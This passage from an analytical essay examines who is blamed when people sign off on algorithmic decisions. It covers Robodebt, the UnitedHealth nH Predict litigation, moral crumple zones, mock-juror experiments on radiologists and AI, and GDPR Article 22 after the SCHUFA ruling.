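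Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior officials in 2017 that the scheme was treating people unfairly. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging income could not establish a debt. His rulings helped the people in those cases. The department did not appeal against them, but it kept averaging other people's income until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt of this kind was unlawful. By then it had unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people.

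A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It named individuals, unlike the Dutch inquiries, which had mostly faulted institutions. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled and had failed in his responsibility to ensure the scheme was lawful. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, had done nothing of substance when she learned of information suggesting it was illegal, and that Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. In a sealed chapter, the Commission referred some people for possible civil or criminal action. Morrison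 rejected the findings against him.

### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

Critics of the American insurer UnitedHealth say that software makes decisions that the company says only doctors make. The dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65. Patients who leave hospital but still need daily nursing or therapy may go to a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer pays only while they need that level of care. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, has managed these stays for UnitedHealth's plans since July 2019.

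Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, writes in the newsletter article *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the nH Predict tool compares a new patient with records of about six million others. The tool estimates how long the patient will stay, how much function they will regain and what help they will need at home.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. Potter writes that the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used artificial intelligence "in place of real medical professionals" to deny care. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First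 Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits that Lokken had these fractures, that someone submitted appeals for him and that the company did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies the central allegations about nH Predict.

Two filings from early 2026 give the fullest accounts of what happens between the prediction and a denial, and they describe the same steps very differently. One is the insurer UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The other is *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Morbey and colleagues (2026).

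| Step | UnitedHealth's account | Plaintiffs' account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nH Predict estimates the length of stay | The estimate helps people plan, for example by arranging home care in time | The estimate works as a recommendation that ignores the patient's circumstances |
| A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, follows the case | The coordinator may use the estimate to help set review dates, and may approve care but not deny it | The coordinator must follow the estimate or face discipline or dismissal |
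| A medical director, who is a doctor, decides doubtful cases | Only the doctor can deny care, and does so on Medicare's criteria without relying on the estimate | The estimate dictates the outcome, and nobody makes a genuine individual decision |

Both accounts could be partly right. According to the insurer, the estimate can influence when a coordinator reviews a stay, and coverage may end at each review. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but nH Predict estimates that one will leave after 14 days and the other after 20. If their coordinators schedule reviews accordingly, the first patient risks a denial almost a week earlier, even if the doctor who signs it never saw the estimate.

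UnitedHealth Group can reply that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway and that coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgement. An early review does no harm if the doctor approves every patient who still needs daily skilled care. The estimate's effect therefore depends on how carefully doctors examine the cases coordinators refer to them. About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays, while naviHealth has about 122 medical directors in all. The company says that each director trains for eight to twelve weeks and reviews every patient's clinical information individually.

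A doctor's signature doesn't prove that such a review took place. Cigna, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over a system called PxDx. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that the system let Cigna's doctors reject claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, doctors formally made every decision but had almost no time to read the files. Nobody has shown that anything similar happened at naviHealth.

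The allegation about discipline concerns an earlier stage of the process. Potter reports that internal documents showed that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average across patients. A coordinator could then let one patient stay longer, but would need another to leave sooner to compensate. Such a target would be hard to reconcile with the company's statement that the estimate is only an aid to planning, because it would give coordinators a reason to refer patients for possible denial around the projected date, even if no doctor ever looked at the projection.

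Unlike a Polish clerk or a hotline worker, the insurer also has a financial interest in shorter stays. UnitedHealth Group answers that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and that reviewing whether patients need care is an accepted way to do so. The insurer can have a financial interest and still be using an accepted method, but neither point shows whether the estimate or a clinician decided Lokken's case.

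### What denial and appeal figures can show

Morbey and colleagues rely on a report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee, published in October 2024. It found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for claims for post-hospital care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise is consistent with the plaintiffs' account but does not isolate the effect of nH Predict. The insurer handed management of this care to naviHealth in the same month that it started using the tool, so reviewers and procedures changed at the same time. The tool was already in use for half of 2019, so that year is an imperfect baseline. The pandemic also changed which patients hospitals sent on for further care.

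The figures also appear to cover more kinds of care than the tool does. The court has accepted evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. A better comparison would separate skilled nursing facilities from those hospitals. If denials rose just as fast where nobody used the tool, the rise probably had another cause.

News reports about the lawsuit often say that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". Potter explains that this is the complaint's figure for the share of appealed denials that patients got overturned. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals, of which 180 succeed, while the other 99,800 denials would go untested.

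Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of denials that were wrong could be almost anything. It would be lowest if every denial that wasn't appealed was right, and highest if every one was wrong. The table compares the complaint's figures with Potter's for all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, when they denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval.

| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible share of wrong denials | Highest possible share |
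| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint against UnitedHealth | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage insurers, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |

People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, which would make the share of all denials that were wrong lower than the reversal rate. But the frailest patients may need care most and have nobody to file an appeal for them, so some of the worst denials probably never reach a reviewer. An appeal may also succeed because of medical records the insurer did not have when it refused to pay, in which case the first decision was reasonable on the evidence available.

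nH Predict estimates how long similar patients have tended to stay, while Medicare's rules base coverage on whether the individual patient still needs daily skilled care. A poor estimate would harm nobody if staff ignored it, but even an estimate that is accurate on average could lead to wrongful denials if staff treated it as a limit.

Having independent doctors review a random sample of denials would avoid the bias in who appeals. The inspector general of the US health department did roughly this with a sample from June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13% of the requests for advance approval that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied met Medicare's coverage rules. This figure doesn't measure nH Predict's error rate, because it covers many insurers and kinds of care and predates UnitedHealth's use of the tool. But it shows that a reversal rate above 80% on appeal can be far from the share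 of all denials that were wrong.

### Where the Lokken case stands

No court has decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. In February 2025 the trial judge, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on the plan documents, in which the insurer promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case is therefore about whether they did, and the plaintiffs could win it without proving that any patient needed more care.

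UnitedHealth asked to begin with the narrower question of whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors for the named patients, but the court refused. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, what its designers wanted it to achieve and whether they meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The order also covers the savings UnitedHealth expected from naviHealth on such care. It includes performance and pay records for coordinators and medical directors, which should help test the allegation about discipline. Some of the documents go back to 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare the insurer's practices before and after it adopted the tool.

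The company does not have to disclose the tool's source code, data or rules. This limits what outside experts can learn about the predictions, but they may not need the code to answer the contractual question. They could compare the projected end of each stay with the date of the denial. If denials clustered around the projected dates for patients whose medical records gave no reason to end the stay then, that would be strong evidence for the plaintiffs. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's summary, adds that the company must identify the staff involved in denials for 300 potential class members. The plaintiffs can therefore also ask those staff how they used the estimate.

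The order cites the Senate report's finding that the insurer's denial rate more than doubled, but only to explain why the documents are relevant. It says the parties can argue later about whether the company uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

Since then the parties have fought mostly over money and timing. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that customers paid too much for plans that did not deliver the promised human review. UnitedHealth sought to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can stop customers from disputing a price that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that it had raised the defence too late. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the defence to be added in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, and the company filed its amended answer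 three days later.

The court has not yet certified the lawsuit as a class action, so it formally concerns only the named plaintiffs. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and expected the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. In a September ruling, she then moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps.

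## Why is harm put down to the person who signed off?

UnitedHealth's defence is that a doctor makes every decision to deny care. If that is true, the doctor is also the obvious person to blame when a denial is wrong. The same goes for a police officer who accepts a low risk level or a hotline worker who closes a report.

Suppose the hotline worker sees a score of 3 for the hungry and unwashed pupil and closes the report, and the child is later badly hurt. The score should have been 18, but a database fault like Allegheny's hid the family's history. Scholars have described three ways that assigning blame can then go wrong. In the problem of many hands, several people were at fault, but their contributions are too spread out for anyone to say who should answer for the harm. In a responsibility gap, nobody was at fault, because nobody had enough control over what the software did. In what Madeleine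 Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the worker takes the blame because she was nearest, although she controlled little of what happened.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers mostly agree that it is fair to blame people for a result only if they had some control over it and knew, or could have known, what might follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) splits control into two parts: the person's action contributed to the result, and the person was free to act differently.

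The hotline worker had control, at least formally, because she could have sent an investigator. She did not know the score was wrong, but she could have found out by opening the county's records, which in Allegheny still held the correct information. Whether she deserves blame therefore depends on whether a reasonable worker would have opened them. It is harder to expect that of a worker with 14 minutes and a queue of callers than of one with an hour to spare.

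People who approve a tool's output vary in how well they can check it. A radiologist who accepts a wrong "normal" result can see the same scan that the software analysed. A Dutch benefits official reviewing an application could not find out why it had scored so high. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an extreme case, the American army's Patriot missile system. Its operators could veto the computer's solution, but they had little control or knowledge because they had ten seconds to act, lacked training, and relied on displays that were confusing and often incorrect.

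Not knowing how a tool works is not in itself an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses American judges who used risk scores without fully understanding how they were calculated, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. A judge can notice that a score conflicts with the case file without knowing the formula. To decide how much weight that conflict deserves, the judge needs to know what the score predicts and how often it is wrong.

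### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability. She started from Joel Feinberg's view that people are to blame for a harm if something faulty they did caused it. When many people build and run a system, both the cause and the fault are hard to trace. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates her argument and extends it to machine learning.

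Nissenbaum found four levels at which it is hard to work out who is responsible for harm. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions. Different teams write different parts of a program. The program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. The hardware may also fail, and it can be hard to tell a hardware failure from a software one. Machine learning involves still more people, including those who collect the data, choose what to predict, compare models and supply ready-made components.

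In the hotline case, a programmer wrote a faulty query, a tester missed it, a manager decided how many calls each worker should take, and the worker did not open the file. If any one of them had acted differently, the child might have been safe.

Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Its software had errors, its makers tested it poorly and exaggerated its reliability, and people did too little to follow up the first accident reports. One operator had learned to ignore its cryptic error messages because there were so many and most didn't involve patient safety. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

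People can still be at fault under that conclusion, because many of those involved could have acted differently. Better records would have made it easier to establish who did what. Cooper and colleagues similarly argue that tracing the harm caused by ready-made machine learning components is a technical challenge that people can solve.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that when some machines cause harm, no one is responsible, however good the records are. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. The manual gives the operator control by making the machine predictable. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory undermines this arrangement, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will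 do.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that has learned the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. An example closer to decision support is a system that examines biopsy images for lung cancer. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which means it raises more false alarms. When it wrongly diagnoses a healthy patient with cancer, Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer, who accepted more false alarms to reduce a more dangerous kind of error.

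The argument is weaker for tools that stay the same between updates, such as Kentucky's 12-question checklist. Developers can measure such a tool's error rate before anyone uses it, and somebody then decides that the rate is acceptable. Matthias replies that a statistic can't rule out any particular error. That is true, but people are often held responsible for risks they chose to run, even if they didn't know whom the risk would harm. Matthias accepts something like this when he says that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings.

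In a footnote, Matthias rejects what he calls the "trivial solution" of having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He points out that the biopsy system is meant for places with no expert, and that if every machine could have one, nobody would need the machine. Hospitals and public agencies have since adopted this solution on a large scale. It closes the responsibility gap only where the expert can check the output. Where she can't, she can be blamed for the decision because she signed off on it, but nobody has more control over it.

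### The crash of Air France 447

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people who operate automated systems can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board.

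Ice had blocked the tubes that measure the plane's airspeed. The autopilot can't work without that measurement, so it handed control to the pilots, and the plane lost its automatic protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, probably in panic, which was wrong because a stalling plane needs its nose down to regain speed. The other pilot tried to correct the mistake, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and one pushed forward while the other pulled back.

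The stall warning then became misleading. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

French investigators found that the frozen tubes started the chain of events and that the crew's responses ultimately led to the crash. They also listed poor feedback from the plane's systems and insufficient training among the causes. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones.

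Under the certification standards Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The autopilot on Flight 447 met these standards. Since they covered the software but not how pilots and software work together, the crew was the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made a serious mistake, but she objects to an explanation that blames only them. They had enough height to recover, and recovering from a stall is basic flying. But they had spent most of their careers watching automated systems rather than flying by hand, and the plane gave them confusing signals.

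### Why "human error" is the easy finding

When staff in a hospital or a benefits office have a formal right to override an algorithm, it is easy to stop the search for a cause at the person who signed off. That person made the last visible choice before the harm, and it is easier to imagine them choosing differently than to imagine a different threshold, a better query or a lighter workload. The blog post *the plurality of accountability (sinks)* quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's remark that a root cause "is simply the place where you stop looking any further".

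What people can see also depends on what was recorded. After an Uber test car killed a woman pushing her bicycle across an Arizona road in 2018, news programmes repeatedly showed two videos, one of the road and one of the safety driver glancing down before the impact. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Two months passed before federal investigators reported two facts that no camera could have shown: the software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features were disabled while Uber's software was driving. The driver may still have been careless, since investigators also asked whether she had been watching her phone.

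Case files can be just as one-sided. They typically record who closed a report and when, but may not record that the score was wrong, that the worker had eleven other calls waiting, or that the last five people who overrode the tool had to justify themselves.

The right to override also lets the vendor say truthfully that its product only advises, and lets the agency say that its staff are free to disagree. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with older industrial disasters, describes providers who disclaim responsibility for downstream harm while liability shifts to users and contractors. Nissenbaum identified a similar habit in 1996, when software companies used their terms of service to keep ownership of a product while disclaiming responsibility for it.

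### Do crumple zones form in welfare and medicine?

Elish says moral crumple zones do not form around every automated system, and she uses the Therac-25 as her counterexample. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the New York Times called the cause a "computer mistake". She says the technicians escaped blame because they could not see that anything had gone wrong, the machine had not worked as designed, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. A crumple zone is more likely after a sudden, public disaster in which the operator seemed able to step in.

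Large benefits scandals fit that standard poorly. The harm built up over years and thousands of cases, and the inquiries into Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair focused mostly on levels well above the staff who handled the files. If anyone near the system was blamed while those schemes were running, it was the people on benefits. Child protection fits better, because a child's death is sudden and public, and a named worker closed the report. However, no case from Allegheny shows a worker being blamed in this way.

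Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it reads 10,000 images, its developers expect about 600 mistakes, and they can say it is performing as promised as long as it makes no more than that. Each mistake is then within the system's specification, as the autopilot's handover was on Flight 447, but a doctor who fails to catch one has no similar allowance for error.

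*Unsafe at any AUC* gives a hypothetical example of a crumple zone, a nurse who is blamed for not catching a chatbot's recommendation of an unsuitable medicine. The comparison with pilots has limits, because a nurse can usually look up a drug in a few minutes, while the pilots had only seconds to act and faced misleading alarms. Clinicians often have the control and knowledge that make blame fair, so the idea applies to them mainly when staffing or software design takes those away.

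### What mock jurors decided

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025. In each case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest, and the patient or family had sued. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

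Bernstein's team used the brain bleed again in a 2026 study with 282 participants. The AI always flagged the scan correctly, and the radiologist always disagreed with it. Half the jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan only after seeing the AI's result, and the others read that the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing it. According to the abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 jurors sided against the radiologist who looked once, and 74 of 140 sided against the one who looked twice.

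| Missed brain bleed | Jurors who sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| 2025: no AI | 56% |
| 2025: AI missed it too | 50% |
| 2025: AI missed it too, and jurors knew how often it misses things | about 33% |
| 2025: AI found it | nearly 75% |
| 2026: AI found it, one reading | 75% |
| 2026: AI found it, two readings | 53% |

A moral crumple zone would be most likely where the AI was wrong and the radiologist went along with it. Half the jurors blamed the radiologist in that case, compared with 56% when there was no AI. Each group had between about 130 and 270 jurors, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. Jurors were therefore little or no more lenient when the AI had made the same mistake, unless they learned its error rate. That fits Elish's idea, but it also fits the simpler view that a radiologist has a duty to read the scan whatever the software shows.

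The extra blame for contradicting a correct AI is partly reasonable. A radiologist who has seen a warning knows more than one who hasn't, so the knowledge condition counts more heavily against them. But the jurors knew that this warning was right, while a radiologist at work sees many flags, some of them false, and can't know which ones a jury will hear about. Bernstein suspects that people imagine AI "gets everything perfect", which would explain why jurors were more sympathetic to the radiologist when told the AI's error rates.

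These shares can replace some of the invented penalties in the earlier model of blame. If the penalty for a missed bleed is proportional to the share of jurors who side with the patient, it is 75 for a radiologist who overrode the AI and 56 for one who worked without it. Suppose the penalty for a needless follow-up test is 10. A self-interested radiologist should then follow a flag unless more than 88% sure that it is false (75/85). With the no-AI penalty, the threshold would be 85% (56/66). Under these assumptions, the extra penalty for overriding the AI pushes radiologists towards following it, but the penalty they would face for a missed bleed even without AI has a much larger effect.

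The double reading brought blame back to roughly the level without AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, though the counts give 41%. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the jurors had read beforehand that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge ordinary in their profession. They seem to have taken the second reading as a sign of care, even though this radiologist missed the bleed both times.

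AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. That can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologist contradicted the machine in both versions. The study also can't separate the effect of the second look from the effect of forming a view before seeing the AI's result. It did not test whether a double reading protects a radiologist when the AI also misses the bleed.

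These jurors judged only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. They could not blame the hospital or the software company, so the experiments can't show whether people blame the radiologist instead of someone else.

### Sharing the blame with a machine

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four other experiments, with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, with no hint about which member had caused it. They then used a slider to divide responsibility between the two. They assigned the human employee 7 to 14 points more out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was another person. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the employee and might have been expected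 to protect themselves.

People blamed the human more partly because they saw the AI as having less freedom to act than a colleague. In the study that measured this perception, it statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. Blaming the human more may be a fair judgement rather than a bias. On most philosophical accounts, software cannot deserve moral blame, so it may be surprising that the AI still received a third or more of the responsibility. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and the slider participants used to assign responsibility left out the bank and the vendor.

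People assign blame differently when they can blame the company behind the software. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants rated an AI, its human user and its developer separately, and blamed the developer most. If people shift blame onto the nearest human partly because nobody has mentioned the developer, the way a newspaper or a court frames the question could greatly affect who gets blamed.

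Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested where people put the blame when they can't put it on an AI. They asked 199 Americans to divide the fault in invented cases, such as a scam that used a cloned voice, between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers counted. The range is too wide to say how common this is, and the users were not professionals reviewing advice. But the result shows that the deploying company doesn't automatically receive the blame people would have given its software.

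People's stated views on responsibility may also differ from how they act on them. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* reports that when punishing cost observers money, they punished people who followed selfish advice equally, whether it came from an AI or a human, despite the small difference in perceived responsibility mentioned earlier.

### Feeling responsible without a real choice

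People who approve a tool's output may not feel responsible for it, even if outsiders hold them responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos of an autonomous delivery drone that encountered ten critical situations, such as bad weather. In each situation, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one. For some participants, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it considered unsafe, leaving four, two or only one. Everyone could also reject all the actions, so even people with a single option formally had a choice. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

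Afterwards, participants with one option felt less morally responsible than the others, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had known less. Having two options rather than six made no significant difference. Participants with one option did not hold the developer more responsible, even though they felt less responsible themselves.

Restricting people's options made them safer, because the AI always left the right action available in the first nine situations. But accuracy improved only for those with one option. So the design that prevented the most crashes also left the overseer feeling least responsible, and it is hard to see what the overseer added.

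Participants with several options felt more responsible, even though they answered just after a crash that none of those options could have prevented. Having a choice may make people feel responsible even when the choice changes nothing. However, the participants with several options had also made more mistakes in the earlier flights, and may have had those in mind. The participants were novices flying an imaginary drone, and they had no employer to answer to.

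Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", which preserve people's feeling of responsibility without giving them real influence. Participants had the right to reject every action, but this was a pseudo-choice because doing nothing could not save the drone, and they used it in fewer than 2% of decisions. A benefits clerk who can only approve a result or send it back to an overloaded supervisor is in a similar position. If she feels as these participants did, she will have less reason to check the result, though the public may still blame her for it.

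### The duty to check

The main objection to sympathy for the person who signed off is that checking is part of a professional's job. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that AI creates no special difficulty in assigning responsibility, because doctors have always acted under uncertainty. If a patient dies because a cancer did not respond to treatment, the doctor's responsibility depends on whether choosing that treatment was justified given what the doctor knew about the likely response. The same test can apply to a decision based on an AI's output.

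This answers Matthias well where doctors know a tool's error rate and can examine the patient themselves. It is also fair to people who lack that information. If a reviewer could not see why the software had selected a case, her decision may have been justified even though it turned out to be wrong. The next question is who kept the reason from her.

A second objection is that spreading the blame can excuse carelessness. If Spanish police never interviewed Lobna Hemid's neighbours, they failed at an ordinary task that had nothing to do with the algorithm. Describing the officers as a moral crumple zone would hide that failure. Nissenbaum listed "the computer as scapegoat" among her barriers to accountability, since people who can blame a computer tend to stop asking what the humans did.

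One party's blame for a harm doesn't have to reduce another's. If a radiologist ignores an obvious bleed and a vendor conceals how often its software misses bleeds, both may be fully to blame. Experiments that make people divide 100 points of blame can't record that judgment, because any points given to the vendor must be taken from the doctor.

Another useful distinction is between blame and the duty to give an account. Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which people are accountable if they must explain themselves to a body that can question them and impose consequences. In the hotline case, the worker would have to explain why she didn't open the file, the programmers how the fault got past their tests, and the county why it allowed so little time for each call. An organisation may also have to answer for what its staff did, as the 2020 ruling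 against Spain's interior ministry shows.

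## When does the law treat a score as the decision?

Some legal protections apply only to decisions that a machine makes alone. An organisation can argue that they don't apply if a person approves each result, even if that person never disagrees with the software. Courts and legislators in Europe and the United States have tried to close this gap, but many of their rules depend on how staff behave, which is hard to prove.

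### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. In each case, the person can at least ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the outcome. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

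The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid. The leading judgment on how far the rule reaches is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general account of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

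The court held that Article 22 still applied to SCHUFA. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. The calculation was solely automated because software produced the score, even if a bank employee was involved later. The score also had a significant effect, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the agency makes an automated decision by calculating it.

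If only the bank's decision had counted, applicants would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA could have refused because it had not made the decision, and the bank generally would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the software actually used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh that claim against the person's rights.

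A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, stresses that the SCHUFA ruling depends on the German court's finding about how banks behave. The same score could therefore count as a decision when it goes to a bank that nearly always follows it, but only as advice when it goes to a bank that decides more independently.

### Applying the test to a benefits office

Suppose a national benefits agency buys fraud scores from a private company. A clerk sees each family's score and decides whether to suspend their payments. Last year the company sent 1,000 scores above 80, and clerks suspended payments in 970 of those cases.

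The company's scoring would probably count as an automated decision, because software calculates a probability about a person and a family that loses its income is significantly affected. The scoring would then be unlawful unless an exception applied. A family that needs the money to live on can hardly give free consent, and benefits do not usually depend on a contract, so the agency would need a law that authorised the scoring and included safeguards. The scoring could then continue, but families could demand an explanation and ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

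If clerks had suspended payments in only 600 of the 1,000 cases, the answer would be less clear, because the court set no percentage at which a recipient starts to draw "strongly" on a score.

The 97% figure is also an agreement rate, so it has the weakness described earlier. Suppose 950 of the families had failed to send in a required form, and the clerks would have suspended their payments without any score. The score then caused at most 20 of the 970 suspensions. The court's phrase "draws strongly" concerns influence, but the evidence in SCHUFA was about how often banks' decisions matched the scores. An agency could try to defend itself by showing what its clerks would have decided without the score, if it had kept a record of that.

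Many agencies calculate their own scores, and it is less certain how the ruling applies to them. The court was worried about a gap in cases with three parties, whereas an agency with its own software can be asked to explain both the score and the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the ruling broadly. In their view, a decision is automated if it rests decisively on the software's output, even if the responsible person has real power to decide otherwise. Poland's profiling of unemployed people would probably have met that test, but the government abolished the profiling before the judgment. Police forces come under a separate EU directive with a similar rule on solely automated decisions.

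Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the package would replace a general ban on automated decisions with a rule that permits them more easily. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped that change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that talks on the final text can't begin until the European Parliament settles its own position.

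### What counts as human intervention?

European data protection authorities have long held that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which had ruled against the childcare benefits model in 2020, tried to make this more concrete in a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025).

Under the draft, a reviewer must be able to consider everything relevant to the decision, including matters the software left out. Software might flag a very large payment as fraud when somebody had misplaced a comma, or treat an empty address field as suspicious when the person's address was protected for safety. A reviewer who can look further, or phone the person, can correct such errors. If reviewers cannot decide what else is relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated.

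The regulator also asks on what basis reviewers can overrule the software. The officials who reviewed Dutch childcare benefits had almost no basis for doing so. Even well-informed reviewers may find it hard to defend a judgement that conflicts with a score. In one of the draft's examples, an interviewer thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, then starts to doubt this because software has rated the applicant 9 based on a cover letter. In another, an intermediary tells both the software's designers and its human assessors not to decide in favour of insurance customers too often, so the assessors may have all the information they need but not be free to use it.

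Because the draft isn't a checklist and the regulator accepts that people have biases of their own, the draft is useful for designing a review process but harder to use to prove that a particular review was a sham.

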